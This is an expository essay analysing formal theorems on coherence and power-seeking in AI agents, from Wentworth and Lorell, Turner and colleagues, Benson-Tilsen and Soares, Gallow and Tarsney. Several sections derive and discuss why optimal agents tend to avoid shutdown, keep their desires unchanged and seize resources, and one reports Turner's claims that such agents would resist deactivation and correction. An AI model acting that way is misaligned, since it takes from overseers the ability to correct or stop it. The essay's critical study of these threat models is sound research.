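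The gym example doesn't depend much on having a good account of what a preference is inside an AI system, though Ngo is right that nobody has one. We could offer the program memberships in different orders and at different prices. If it kept ending up with worse deals than it had turned down, "it likes agreeing to things" would become either a real prediction or an excuse. We can't tell from Grace's argument which goals an agent will have. If agents stay close to where they started as they become more consistent, an AI that then pursues money, points or clicks will do so because it already cared about them.

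### A theorem about the final state

Coherence also doesn't determine how far ahead an agent looks, since the twitching robot doesn't look ahead at all. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) instead assume that an agent cares only about how things end, and ask which policies make sense for it.

The setting is a deterministic MDP, in which the current state and action determine the next state. The process runs until a final time T. Each state has a value at time T, and there is no earlier reward. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so the interesting question is whether a policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal.

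To find out, we work backward from the end, which is called backward induction. Write V[S, t] for the best final value that the agent can still reach if it is in state S at time t. At time T this is just the value of S. At earlier times,

V[S, t] = the maximum of V[S′, t + 1] over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when, at every step, it moves to a state with the highest V among those it can reach.

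Wentworth and Lorell's example is a policy that always stays put, although the agent could move from any state to any other at every step. Suppose there are three rooms, and ending in A is worth 1, in B 2, and in C 3. At any time before the last move, the agent can still reach C from every room, so every room has a V of 3. The agent can therefore wait in any room until the last move, when it must go to C. If it starts in A and always stays put, it gets 1 when it could have had 3.

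Staying in A is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B and C, and the same condition applies to staying in B or in C. So staying put can be optimal in all three only if they have the same value, which means the agent doesn't care where it ends up.

The general proof works by finding inconsistent choices. Suppose that at some time there are two states from which the agent could move to either X or Y, and the policy chooses X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice means that V for X is at least as high as V for Y, and the second means the reverse, so they are equal. The final state that the policy reaches from X must therefore have the same value as the final state it reaches from Y.

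Each inconsistency of this kind forces some final states to have equal value, and these equalities can link up into chains. If the chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value. If they don't, we can sort the final states into groups of equal value and rank one group above another whenever the policy picks a state in the first over a state in the second. A cycle in this ranking would force further equalities and merge the groups involved, so we can number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as values. The policy is then optimal for values that are not all equal.

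The agent makes no trades here, and nobody is trying to take its money. Wentworth and Lorell think this answers the objection that nobody will really money-pump an AI. Like Omohundro's driver, an agent that stays in room A loses out without anyone exploiting it, because it misses room C. The theorem assumes no uncertainty about the current state, and Wentworth and Lorell say that adding such uncertainty breaks the proof. The result does extend to policies that are only nearly optimal.

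### Why earlier rewards have to be zero

The result depends on the agent getting no reward before the end. If we can choose the earlier rewards freely, every policy is optimal for some reward function. As with the twitching robot's utility function, we can reward the policy at each step for whatever it does, by enough to outweigh anything that comes later. For example, an agent that starts in room A and receives 10 for each step it stays put should stay there, even if room C is worth 3 at the end.

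Wentworth and Lorell compare the limits coherence puts on behavior to the limits on electric fields. We can produce any field by placing charges in the right spots, so we can't tell from its shape alone whether something is an electric field. The possible fields are much more restricted in a vacuum, where there are no charges. Similarly, coherence restricts behavior only when the agent isn't already getting what it cares about. An incoherent agent can still be a maximizer, but then fairly short-range objectives must dominate its behavior.

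The restriction also disappears if states record the past. One reader of the theorem imagined a building with a front door and a side door, each leading to both prize room A and prize room B. A policy that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door is inconsistent if only the room matters. But if the state also records which door the agent used, then "A through the front door" and "A through the side door" are different final states, and the policy is optimal for an agent that values having walked straight ahead. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, added that if the agent always starts in the same place and paths never meet again after they split, any path it takes is the best way to reach that path's endpoint.

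Because the laws of physics preserve information, a preference for never telling a lie could in principle be restated as an absurdly complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. Byrnes doesn't think this matters much in practice, because as far as anyone can measure, many different histories lead to the same future. An agent that only cares what a ledger contains on January 1, 2050, can do whatever it likes for years and then hack the ledger, whereas one that cares about not lying can't make up for a lie by editing the record.

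### Does the restriction assume the conclusion?

The commenter keith_wynroe accepted the theorem but asked whether it begged the question, since it starts with values on final states and an agent trying to reach the best of them, rather than deriving a utility function from preferences. He also thought that people moved back and forth between two claims. One is that any rational agent can be represented as maximizing some utility function, which is hard to dispute. The other is that a superintelligent AI will maximize a utility function over the kinds of things that would make it frightening, and he saw no argument for this second claim.

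Wentworth replied that he used to answer this by arguing that developers will train AI systems to use resources like money and energy efficiently, because people care about these resources and can measure them. He still thinks this is right, but he now prefers an answer based on distance. For most systems, any utility function that fits their behavior is mostly about details close to the system in time and space. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans steers parts of the world that are far away, so it must behave approximately as if it maximizes a utility function over those parts. This answer requires some notion of time and space, but it doesn't require deciding what counts as a resource.

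keith_wynroe agreed that long-term planners are more worrying, but he had two further doubts. He thought that an AI could make long-term plans and have sensible preferences about resources without being a relentless optimizer of them, especially if it left some options unranked. He also argued that we can take any system, look at its effects on some distant region, and define a utility function that ranks exactly those effects highest.

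The second doubt is sound for a single run but not for a whole policy. If we only watch the agent start in room A and stay there until the end, we can say that it likes A best. To see that it doesn't, we have to know that it would also have stayed in B and in C. So the theorem has content, provided we know what an agent would do from many starting points and its states don't record how it got there. But it shows only that if an agent steers toward the distant future, its choices must fit together in a certain way. It doesn't show that capable agents will steer toward the distant future. The appeal to developers' interests might show that, but it is a prediction about what people will build.

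### An agent that wants to own nothing

Even a perfectly coherent agent that cares about the future may not want to end up with resources. For example, an agent could prefer to own as little as possible at the end, with a utility of 0 for owning nothing, −1 for owning one thing, and −10 for owning ten. If it ranks gambles by expected utility, it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It is indifferent, for instance, between owning five things for certain and a coin flip between owning none and owning ten. It would turn down a gift of $1 million, and it would rather be robbed than keep what it owns. Its preferences contain no inconsistency for the pressure Grace describes to remove. The agent also fits Wentworth and Lorell's setting, because it assigns values only to final states and those values are not all equal.

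What the same agent does also depends on the time span it cares about. Suppose it owns only a phone, and ten parcels are due to arrive tomorrow. If it wants to own as little as possible tonight, it throws the phone away at once, and tomorrow it has ten parcels. If it wants to own as little as possible tomorrow night, it keeps the phone until morning, calls to cancel the delivery, and then throws the phone away. Both versions are coherent, but only the one that looks further ahead has a use for the phone.

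So this agent isn't entirely free of instrumental goals. If it cared about what it owned fifty years from now, it might want considerable influence over anyone who could leave it something in a will. But it would want no more influence than it needed for that purpose, and would have no reason to keep any once it could receive nothing more. C4 allows for agents like this because it is a claim about most utility functions, not all. Whether an actual AI would be one of the exceptions depends on its goals, which we can't discover by checking whether they are consistent.

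## How theorems about optimal policies derive power-seeking

To prove a claim about most utility functions, such as C4, we need to know which ones to count. The hallway example counted the possible orders of three rewards. We can do the same for a robot that cares only about its final outcome, and can either shut down now or stay on and then choose A or B. If its utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the possibilities are:

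| Shut down | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on, choose A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on, choose A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on, choose B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on, choose B |

Staying on is best in four of the six rows, as it was for the patient robot in the hallway. We can also reach this result without listing the rows, which helps when there are thousands of outcomes. In any row where shutting down is best, swapping the utility of shutting down with that of A or B gives a row where staying on is best. The two rows where shutting down is best yield four different rows this way, so staying on must be best at least twice as often as shutting down. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the same example with the video game character Pac-Man, who can run into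 a ghost now or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple.

Turner, Smith and colleagues used swaps like these to prove theorems about MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which first appeared in 2019. The theorems below are from the version published in 2021. Thorstad calls their model the Orbital Markov Model and notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on it. Tarsney's model is closer to the table, with finite decision trees and utilities over final outcomes. An MDP is harder to analyze because the agent collects rewards along the way and each move affects which states it can reach later.

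### A building with two wings

Turner and colleagues explain their theorems with a small environment of eight states, which we can picture as a building. The robot starts at a fork and has three possible moves:

- It can switch itself off, after which it stays off forever.
- It can go to the left door, and from there to a workshop or a stairwell. It can stay in the workshop as long as it likes, but after one step in the stairwell it has to go to the workshop.
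- It can go to the right door, and from there to a library or a lounge. It can stay in either room and move between them.

The robot can't go back to a door or to the fork. The two wings have the same layout, except that the robot can stay in the lounge but not in the stairwell. Each move has only one possible result, although the theorems also cover environments where a move can have several.

Turner and colleagues assign no rewards to the states at first because they want to know what the layout alone implies about optimal behavior.

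### Options as ways of spending time

What a policy is worth depends only on how much time the robot spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution. It assigns each state x the number

f(x) = Σ γᵗ · P(the robot is in x at step t)

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. To get the value of the policy, we multiply each state's f(x) by its reward and add up the results.

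Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is in the workshop. If it stays there, its visit distribution is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the workshop and 0 for every other state. If it alternates between the workshop and the stairwell, the distribution is about 5.3 for the workshop and 4.7 for the stairwell. These are its only two options, because Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always do the same thing in the same state. A robot that is off has one option. Giving the robot a second button with the same effect as the first would not add an option, since both buttons lead to the same visit distribution.

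In the library, the robot can stay there, move to the lounge and stay there, or alternate between the two. Alternating is never better than both of the other options, because the robot does at least as well by staying in whichever room has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if it is the single best option for at least one reward function and one value of γ, and only non-dominated options matter for their theorems. (An option that fails this test isn't necessarily a dominated strategy in the sense used for money pumps, because the alternative that does at least as well may depend on the rewards.) Alternating between the workshop and the stairwell is non-dominated, because a robot starting in the workshop has no other way to spend much time in the stairwell.

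Suppose we have a probability distribution over reward functions, which might represent our uncertainty about which one the robot's designers will choose. The optimality probability of an action is the probability that a reward function drawn from this distribution has an optimal policy that takes the action.

For example, suppose the rewards of the eight states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If γ is 0, only the next state's reward matters, so each of the robot's three moves at the fork has a 1/3 chance of being optimal. But if we are certain that only the left door has a reward, going left is optimal with probability 1. So we can't say which actions tend to be optimal without assuming something about which reward functions to expect.

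### How to measure power

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an agent gets if it starts in state s and follows an optimal policy, so it measures how well the agent can achieve one goal. Averaging it over many reward functions gives a first measure of power.

This average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't affect. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. So they subtract the first reward and rescale the rest:

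POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E means the average over the distribution of reward functions, and R(s) is the reward for s. The result is the average reward per step, from the next step on, of an agent that knows its reward function and acts optimally. (It is a weighted average, with less weight on later steps.)

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the robot's average optimal value is 10 × 1/2 = 5. Subtracting the average first reward of 1/2 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 1/2.

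In the library, the robot can spend every later step in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward. The probability that both rewards are below x is x², so the average of the higher one is

∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

The library's average optimal value is 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. Subtracting 1/2 leaves 6, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 2/3. The 9 is γ/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.9, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ cancels this term for every γ between 0 and 1, so the library's POWER is always 2/3, just as the off state's is always 1/2.

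The workshop's POWER falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the robot can be in the stairwell only every other step, even when the stairwell has the higher reward.

If the robot could choose among n rooms on the next step and stay in any of them, its POWER would be n/(n + 1). No state can have more POWER than the average of the highest reward in the whole environment, which is 8/9 here. A state reaches that limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

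POWER also changes little when the agent makes a move it can undo. Suppose the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. For a patient agent, large changes in POWER come from moves it can't quickly reverse, like switching itself off.

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, a robot can seek power by walking into a room with a second exit, which is much less than we normally mean by "seeking power".

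An older measure called empowerment depends on what an agent can reach after a fixed number of steps. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent could bring about by then. Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose the number of steps. They also object that the measure can rate two states equally even when only one lets the agent choose an early and a later stop independently.

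The paper's measure, POWER, still depends on the distribution of reward functions. If we are certain that the off state has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, then "off" has a POWER of 1 and the library has a POWER of 0. To say that the library usually offers more power, we need a way to compare distributions.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues make the comparison by rearranging rewards. If the eight states have eight different rewards, we can assign them to the states in 8! = 40,320 ways. The resulting set of reward functions is called an orbit. We can also form the orbit of a probability distribution over reward functions by relabeling the states. A single known reward function is the special case of a distribution with no uncertainty.

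In the theorems' sense, a claim such as "going right is at least as good as going left" holds for most reward functions if every orbit contains at least as many functions for which right does better as functions for which left does better. Functions for which neither does better don't count for either side.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split counts. For example, the orbit of a function that rewards one state with 1 and all others with 0 has eight members, one for each state. Going left is optimal and going right isn't if the rewarded state is the left door, the workshop or the stairwell. The reverse is true if it is the right door, the library or the lounge. If it is "off", neither is optimal, and if it is the fork, both are. The split is three to three, so in this orbit going left and going right are each optimal for "most" reward functions.

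Counting also gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### The swap that proves the theorems

To compare the library with the workshop, we swap the labels of the two wings. The library replaces the workshop, the lounge replaces the stairwell, and the right door replaces the left door. From the workshop, the robot can stay put or alternate between workshop and stairwell. After the swap, these options become staying in the library and alternating between library and lounge. The robot can do both from the library, and it can also move to the lounge and stay there. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the library's set of options contains a copy of the workshop's.

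If the workshop has a higher optimal value than the library under a reward function R, we can swap the rewards of the two wings to get a new function, R′. For example, if R gives 1 to the workshop and the stairwell and 0 to everything else, R′ gives 1 to the library and the lounge instead. With γ = 0.9, the workshop has an optimal value of 10 and the library 0 under R, and these values are reversed under R′.

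The same reversal happens for every R that favors the workshop. Anything the robot can do from the workshop under R, it can do from the library under R′ for the same total reward. And anything it can do from the workshop under R′, it can do from the library under R. This gives a chain of inequalities:

V*(library, R′) ≥ V*(workshop, R) > V*(library, R) ≥ V*(workshop, R′)

So the library is better than the workshop under R′. Swapping the wings again takes us back to R, so two different functions can't have the same partner. Each function in the orbit that favors the workshop therefore has its own partner that favors the library, so we know without solving for any optimal policy that at least as many functions favor the library as favor the workshop.

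The argument doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the stairwell has a reward of 1, the library has 0.6, and everything else has 0. With γ = 0.9, a robot at the fork should go right, because 0.6 at every step is better than 1 at every other step. If we swap the wings, the lounge has a reward of 1 and the workshop has 0.6, and the robot should still go right. In this orbit, going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left.

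Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.6 is the general version for POWER. If the options from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over reward functions, at every γ from 0 to 1. If the first state also has a non-dominated option that isn't part of the copy, the reverse claim is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

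By this proposition, the library usually has at least as much POWER as the workshop, and both usually have at least as much as "off". But each comparison may hold for a different set of distributions, so it doesn't follow that most distributions rank the library first, the workshop second and "off" last.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 is about actions. It compares two actions that an agent could take in some state, and requires that the options after the first contain a copy of the options after the second. With one more condition for each, it has two conclusions, both of which hold at every γ from 0 to 1:

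- If the agent can't return to its current state after taking the second action, the first action leads to at least as much POWER on average, for most distributions over reward functions.
- If these two actions (or others with exactly the same effects) are the only way to get from the current state to any of the states that lie beyond them, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal, for most distributions over reward functions.

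Going right and going left at the fork meet all of these conditions. The robot can't return to the fork, and it can enter each wing only through that wing's door. Going right gives it the extra option of settling in the lounge, so the reverse claims are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

We can see why the second conclusion needs its condition by adding a hatch that leads straight from the fork to the library. If only the workshop has a reward, going left is optimal. After we swap the wings, only the library has a reward, but the robot should use the hatch instead of the right door because the hatch gets it there a step sooner. The swap therefore no longer turns a reward function that favors going left into one that favors going right.

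The proposition applies to patient and impatient agents alike, but only when the options match exactly, including in their timing. It therefore doesn't cover the comparison we care about most, between going right and switching off. A robot that switches itself off is in its final state on the next step, while a robot that goes right must first spend a step at the door, where it can't stay. So no option on the right exactly matches switching off, and a low reward at the door can deter an impatient robot, just as the chess table did in the hallway.

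Turner and colleagues also apply the proposition, more loosely, to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would only reduce the robot's options.

### Where patient agents end up

Turner and colleagues avoid the timing problem by considering agents that maximize their average reward per step over an infinite future, which they treat as the case where γ is 1. One step at a door makes no difference to this average. Only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state matters, and they call these shares a recurrent state distribution.

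From the fork, the robot has five non-dominated ways to divide its time in the long run. It can spend all of it off, in the workshop, in the library or in the lounge, or divide it equally between the workshop and the stairwell. (It could also divide its time between the library and the lounge, but that is never better than both of the alternatives.)

Theorem 6.13 compares a larger set of these long-run patterns, D, with a smaller set, D′. It requires that D contain a copy of D′, and that the patterns in D and D′ share no states with the agent's other non-dominated patterns. The second condition ensures that swapping rewards between D and D′ doesn't change how good those other patterns are. When both conditions hold, ending up in D is optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as ending up in D′. If D also has a non-dominated pattern that isn't part of the copy, the same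 claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

For shutdown, let D′ contain only "off" and let D contain every other pattern. D contains a copy of D′, since we can swap "off" with the library, and no patterns remain outside the two sets that could share a state with either. So avoiding "off" in the long run is optimal for at least as many reward functions as ending up there. In the orbit of functions that reward a single state, staying on is better for four (those that reward the workshop, the stairwell, the library or the lounge), and switching off is better for one (the function that rewards "off"). If the rewarded state is the fork or one of the doors, the robot has nothing to gain in the long run, so the choice doesn't matter.

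The same argument works for any state where an agent could remain forever. A robot in an empty room could idle at the center, and for most reward functions there is some other place where it would do at least as well. But it may still cross the center on its way there. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so if it is optimal to end up elsewhere, the robot must never enter the off state.

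Turner and colleagues make the same point about Pac-Man. If he moves left, he dies and reaches a "game over" screen that never changes, while other moves leave thousands of long-run patterns reachable. They keep the game's rules but not its scoring, so most of the reward functions they count have nothing to do with eating dots. An agent that maximizes average reward still survives under most of the functions counted.

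*From single choice to successive choices*, a LessWrong post, stresses that the general result holds only for average reward (γ = 1), which does not count rewards received before the agent reaches its final loop. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so if an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave a similar result for the probability that an action is optimal to future work.

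Theorem 6.13 also concerns where an agent ends up, not the route it takes. If several routes lead to the same place, the optimal route may not be the one with the most power along it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where, at γ = 1 and with rewards drawn independently from a uniform distribution, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3.

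An action can lead to more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal, because POWER is an average, while the probability of being optimal depends on how often an action comes out ahead. Similarly, a bet that pays $100 one time in three pays more on average than a sure $10, but two times in three the $10 would have been better. So the definitions alone don't make seeking POWER optimal, and the theorems need their conditions. The conclusion is safest at a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

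### From half to three-quarters

A single swap can only show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of each orbit. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million different swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that the number of swaps matters.

In the building, we can swap "off" with the workshop, the library or the lounge, since the robot can stay in all three. If a reward function makes "off" the best place to end up, each swap produces a function that makes a different place best. These functions are all different from one another, and no other starting function produces any of them. So for every function that favors "off", at least three favor staying on, and avoiding "off" maximizes average reward for at least three-quarters of every orbit. (This share includes functions for which the choice doesn't matter.)

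With n swaps that don't interfere with one another, the share is at least n/(n + 1). The three outcomes in the table allow two swaps, which gives the two-thirds we counted. If an agent could settle in any of 99 states other than "off", avoiding shutdown would be optimal for at least 99% of the reward functions in every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

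The bound is a minimum, so the true share can be higher. If rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the chance that "off" is the robot's best long-run choice is about 23.5%. This is slightly less than a quarter because dividing its time between the workshop and the stairwell is sometimes best.

### What the theorems leave unproved

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues write that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In the building, however, nobody tries to deactivate the robot, and it switches off only if it chooses to. To apply the theorem to people trying to switch the robot off, we need a model in which it can stop them, and in which stopping them leaves it with more long-run patterns than giving in does. The second condition is easy to meet if we represent being off as a single state that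 the robot can never leave. But the conclusion is then about that model, and it depends on the robot actually having a way to resist.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The MDP has only one agent, so other people or machines can appear only as part of the rules for how states change. POWER measures what that agent can achieve, so it can rise without anyone else losing anything. For example, a robot that walks into the right wing gains options, but whether anyone else loses anything depends on whether they wanted to use the library.

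Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. Proving the conjecture that they do would require a measure of the other agents' power and a broad class of environments in which that power falls as the first agent's rises. Such environments are easy to imagine, for example ones with a fixed supply of land or energy, but the scarcity would be an additional assumption about the world that isn't part of the symmetry argument.

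In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further than the conjecture. He predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also takes his theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most agents' goals conflict with ours. That last claim may well be true, but it is a separate premise, because the theorems don't compare an agent's goals with anyone else's.

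The theorems also assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an exactly optimal policy. Irregular chance events can make it hard to find exact copies. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold beyond these limits, but said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since become more critical of the framework. In a warning added to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, his post about the stronger bound, he says that reward functions are not goals and that real-world policies are not optimal.

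## How much the theorems predict when an agent's goals are unknown

An orbit can contain thousands of reward functions, but an actual AI system has only one set of goals. Even if avoiding shutdown is optimal for 99% of every orbit, a given system's goals may be in the other 1%. To predict its behavior from that percentage, we need some reason to treat its goals as a random draw from the orbit. Researchers have also derived similar results outside MDPs, and comparing these with Turner and colleagues' results helps to separate what depends on the MDP model from what depends on the treatment of unknown goals.

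### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe made up of separate regions. At each time step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state, and it follows a strategy that maximizes its utility, which is the sum of these values.

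Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips in a factory and doesn't care what happens to a nearby valley. It could cover the valley with solar panels, which take 5 units of energy to build and eventually return 8. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch" because it returns the resources it uses, plus extra. The agent loses nothing as long as it doesn't need the 5 units elsewhere in the meantime. If the 3 extra units would let it make more paperclips, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the valley in some way.

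This holds even if the agent cares a little about the valley. Let c be the largest difference that the valley's state can make to the agent's utility. If using the extra resources in the factory adds more than c to that utility, every optimal strategy still takes them.

There are exceptions. The agent leaves a region alone if extracting resources there would use up more resources than it yields. It trades with the people who live there as long as trade yields more than force would. And it may spare a region if it values the region's state highly enough in itself, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't think this would necessarily make the inhabitants safe.

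They illustrate the danger with a universe of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Each region has a weight, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions with high weights. If the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 2, the agent gains by scrambling 1s in the first to make 1s in the second. If the human region has a high weight, the agent fills it with 1s, which may not be what the people there want either.

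In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) replies that an agent who cares nothing for humanity would, unsurprisingly, treat it badly. The weights in the example come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and he sees no reason why the designers would give the human region a low weight. If that weight is high, the same theorems describe an agent that moves resources into the human region.

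The solar panel result therefore shows what an agent will do if it cares little about a region, but not how many agents are like this or how likely ours is to be one of them.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* adds a probability distribution over goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. The number D(W) measures how well a possible world W would satisfy her. He assumes that D(W) has the same expected value for every world, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that value, and that learning how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another.

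His worlds also include Sia's actions. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to turn humanity's atoms into computers, and he thinks a realistic model has to allow for that preference.

Under these assumptions, if Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one, however we describe them. If her only options were to seize power or not, random desires would give us no reason to expect one over the other.

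Predictable tendencies appear only when Sia has at least three options or can make further choices later. For example, suppose she can have one of ten prizes. On the first day she can take prize *a* or wait, on the second day she can take prize *b* or wait, and so on until the tenth day, when she has to take the last one. She is as likely to prefer *a* to any other given prize as the reverse, but she takes *a* on the first day only if she prefers it to all nine others. If the ten values of D are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each prize has a 1/10 chance of being her favorite, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

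This is Gallow's bias toward choices that allow more choices later. The bias remains if Sia commits to a complete plan at the start instead of working backward from her future decisions, because only one of the ten possible plans includes choosing *a* on the first day.

The same mechanism favors keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, but could first change her desires so that she would certainly choose *a*. If she does, she gets *a* with altered desires. If she doesn't, she keeps her old desires and gets whichever of *a* and *b* she prefers. If the values of these three possible outcomes again come from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds probability that the best one requires keeping her desires.

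Gallow's remaining bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. To derive it, he also assumes that the values of D follow the same normal distribution. The value of an act that leads to one world for certain has some standard deviation σ. The value of an act that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability is the average of two independent values, which tends to be less extreme and has a standard deviation of about 0.71σ. So when there are at least three acts, the certain one is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia has one certain act and two coin flips, each between its own pair of worlds, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%.

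None of these biases favors survival or resources as such. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play in the first round than to take the safe option. This result assumes that she may care about when and how she stops. If she cared only about whether she ended up alive, she would play only if she wanted to die, and she would be as likely to play as not.

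Gallow also doubts that a bias toward having more choices later would lead Sia to eliminate people. People might threaten her survival, but other agents tend to force more decisions on her, so she might face fewer choices in a future without them. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

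### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about how we should spread our probabilities over goals. His agent maximizes expected utility over at least three possible final outcomes. He calls the agent "random" if its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives a function that is just as likely.
- Every range of utility functions, however narrow, has some positive probability.
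- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

He then asks whether a random agent will tend to choose the more powerful of two positions. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

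For Tarsney, power is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. How much power a position gives depends on which lotteries over final outcomes the agent can bring about from there. He compares positions in four ways:

| A position gives more power than another if its lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's lotteries and more | strict |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | absolute |
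| include a relabeled copy of the other's lotteries and more | weak |
| extend beyond a relabeled copy of the other's in every direction | strict |

"In every direction" means that an agent in the stronger position can take any lottery available in the weaker one and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes gains from this, because it can move probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

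Survival roughly fits the first row. If an agent is destroyed, the world is left to one fixed lottery, which the agent could usually have had by surviving and doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power come close to fitting the second row if having more of them helps with every goal. Tarsney admits that both examples are somewhat idealized, since almost every real choice closes off some options while opening others.

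The third row is closest to Turner and colleagues' swaps, and it gives only weak convergence. Suppose one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other leads to a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the second option contains a copy of the first plus an extra lottery. But an agent chooses the first option if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, so the extra lottery makes neither choice more likely.

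Gallow thinks that power is trivially useful if we define it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Being able to dance the Macarena without giving anything up would be just as useful, and we don't expect superintelligent AIs to dance it. Tarsney's definitions don't refer to the agent's own ends, but he grants that his results for the first two rows are elementary. He replies that they also help show what an agent would give up for power. If one position is better than another in the sense of the second row, any random agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance to reach the better one.

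### Why power can't rank every option

A measure of power that compared any two positions would be more useful. Tarsney proves that no such complete ranking can be even weakly convergent unless we know more about the distribution of goals than that it meets his three conditions.

His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up. With four, an agent might have to choose between these powers:

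- Veto: rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3.
- Boost: raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and get each of the other three with probability 1/6.

Suppose the agent is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, but we don't know which outcome is the bad one. The agent can use the veto to rule that outcome out and get an expected utility of 1, while the boost gives it at most 5/6. If the agent is instead hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, the veto gives it 1/3 and the boost gives it 1/2.

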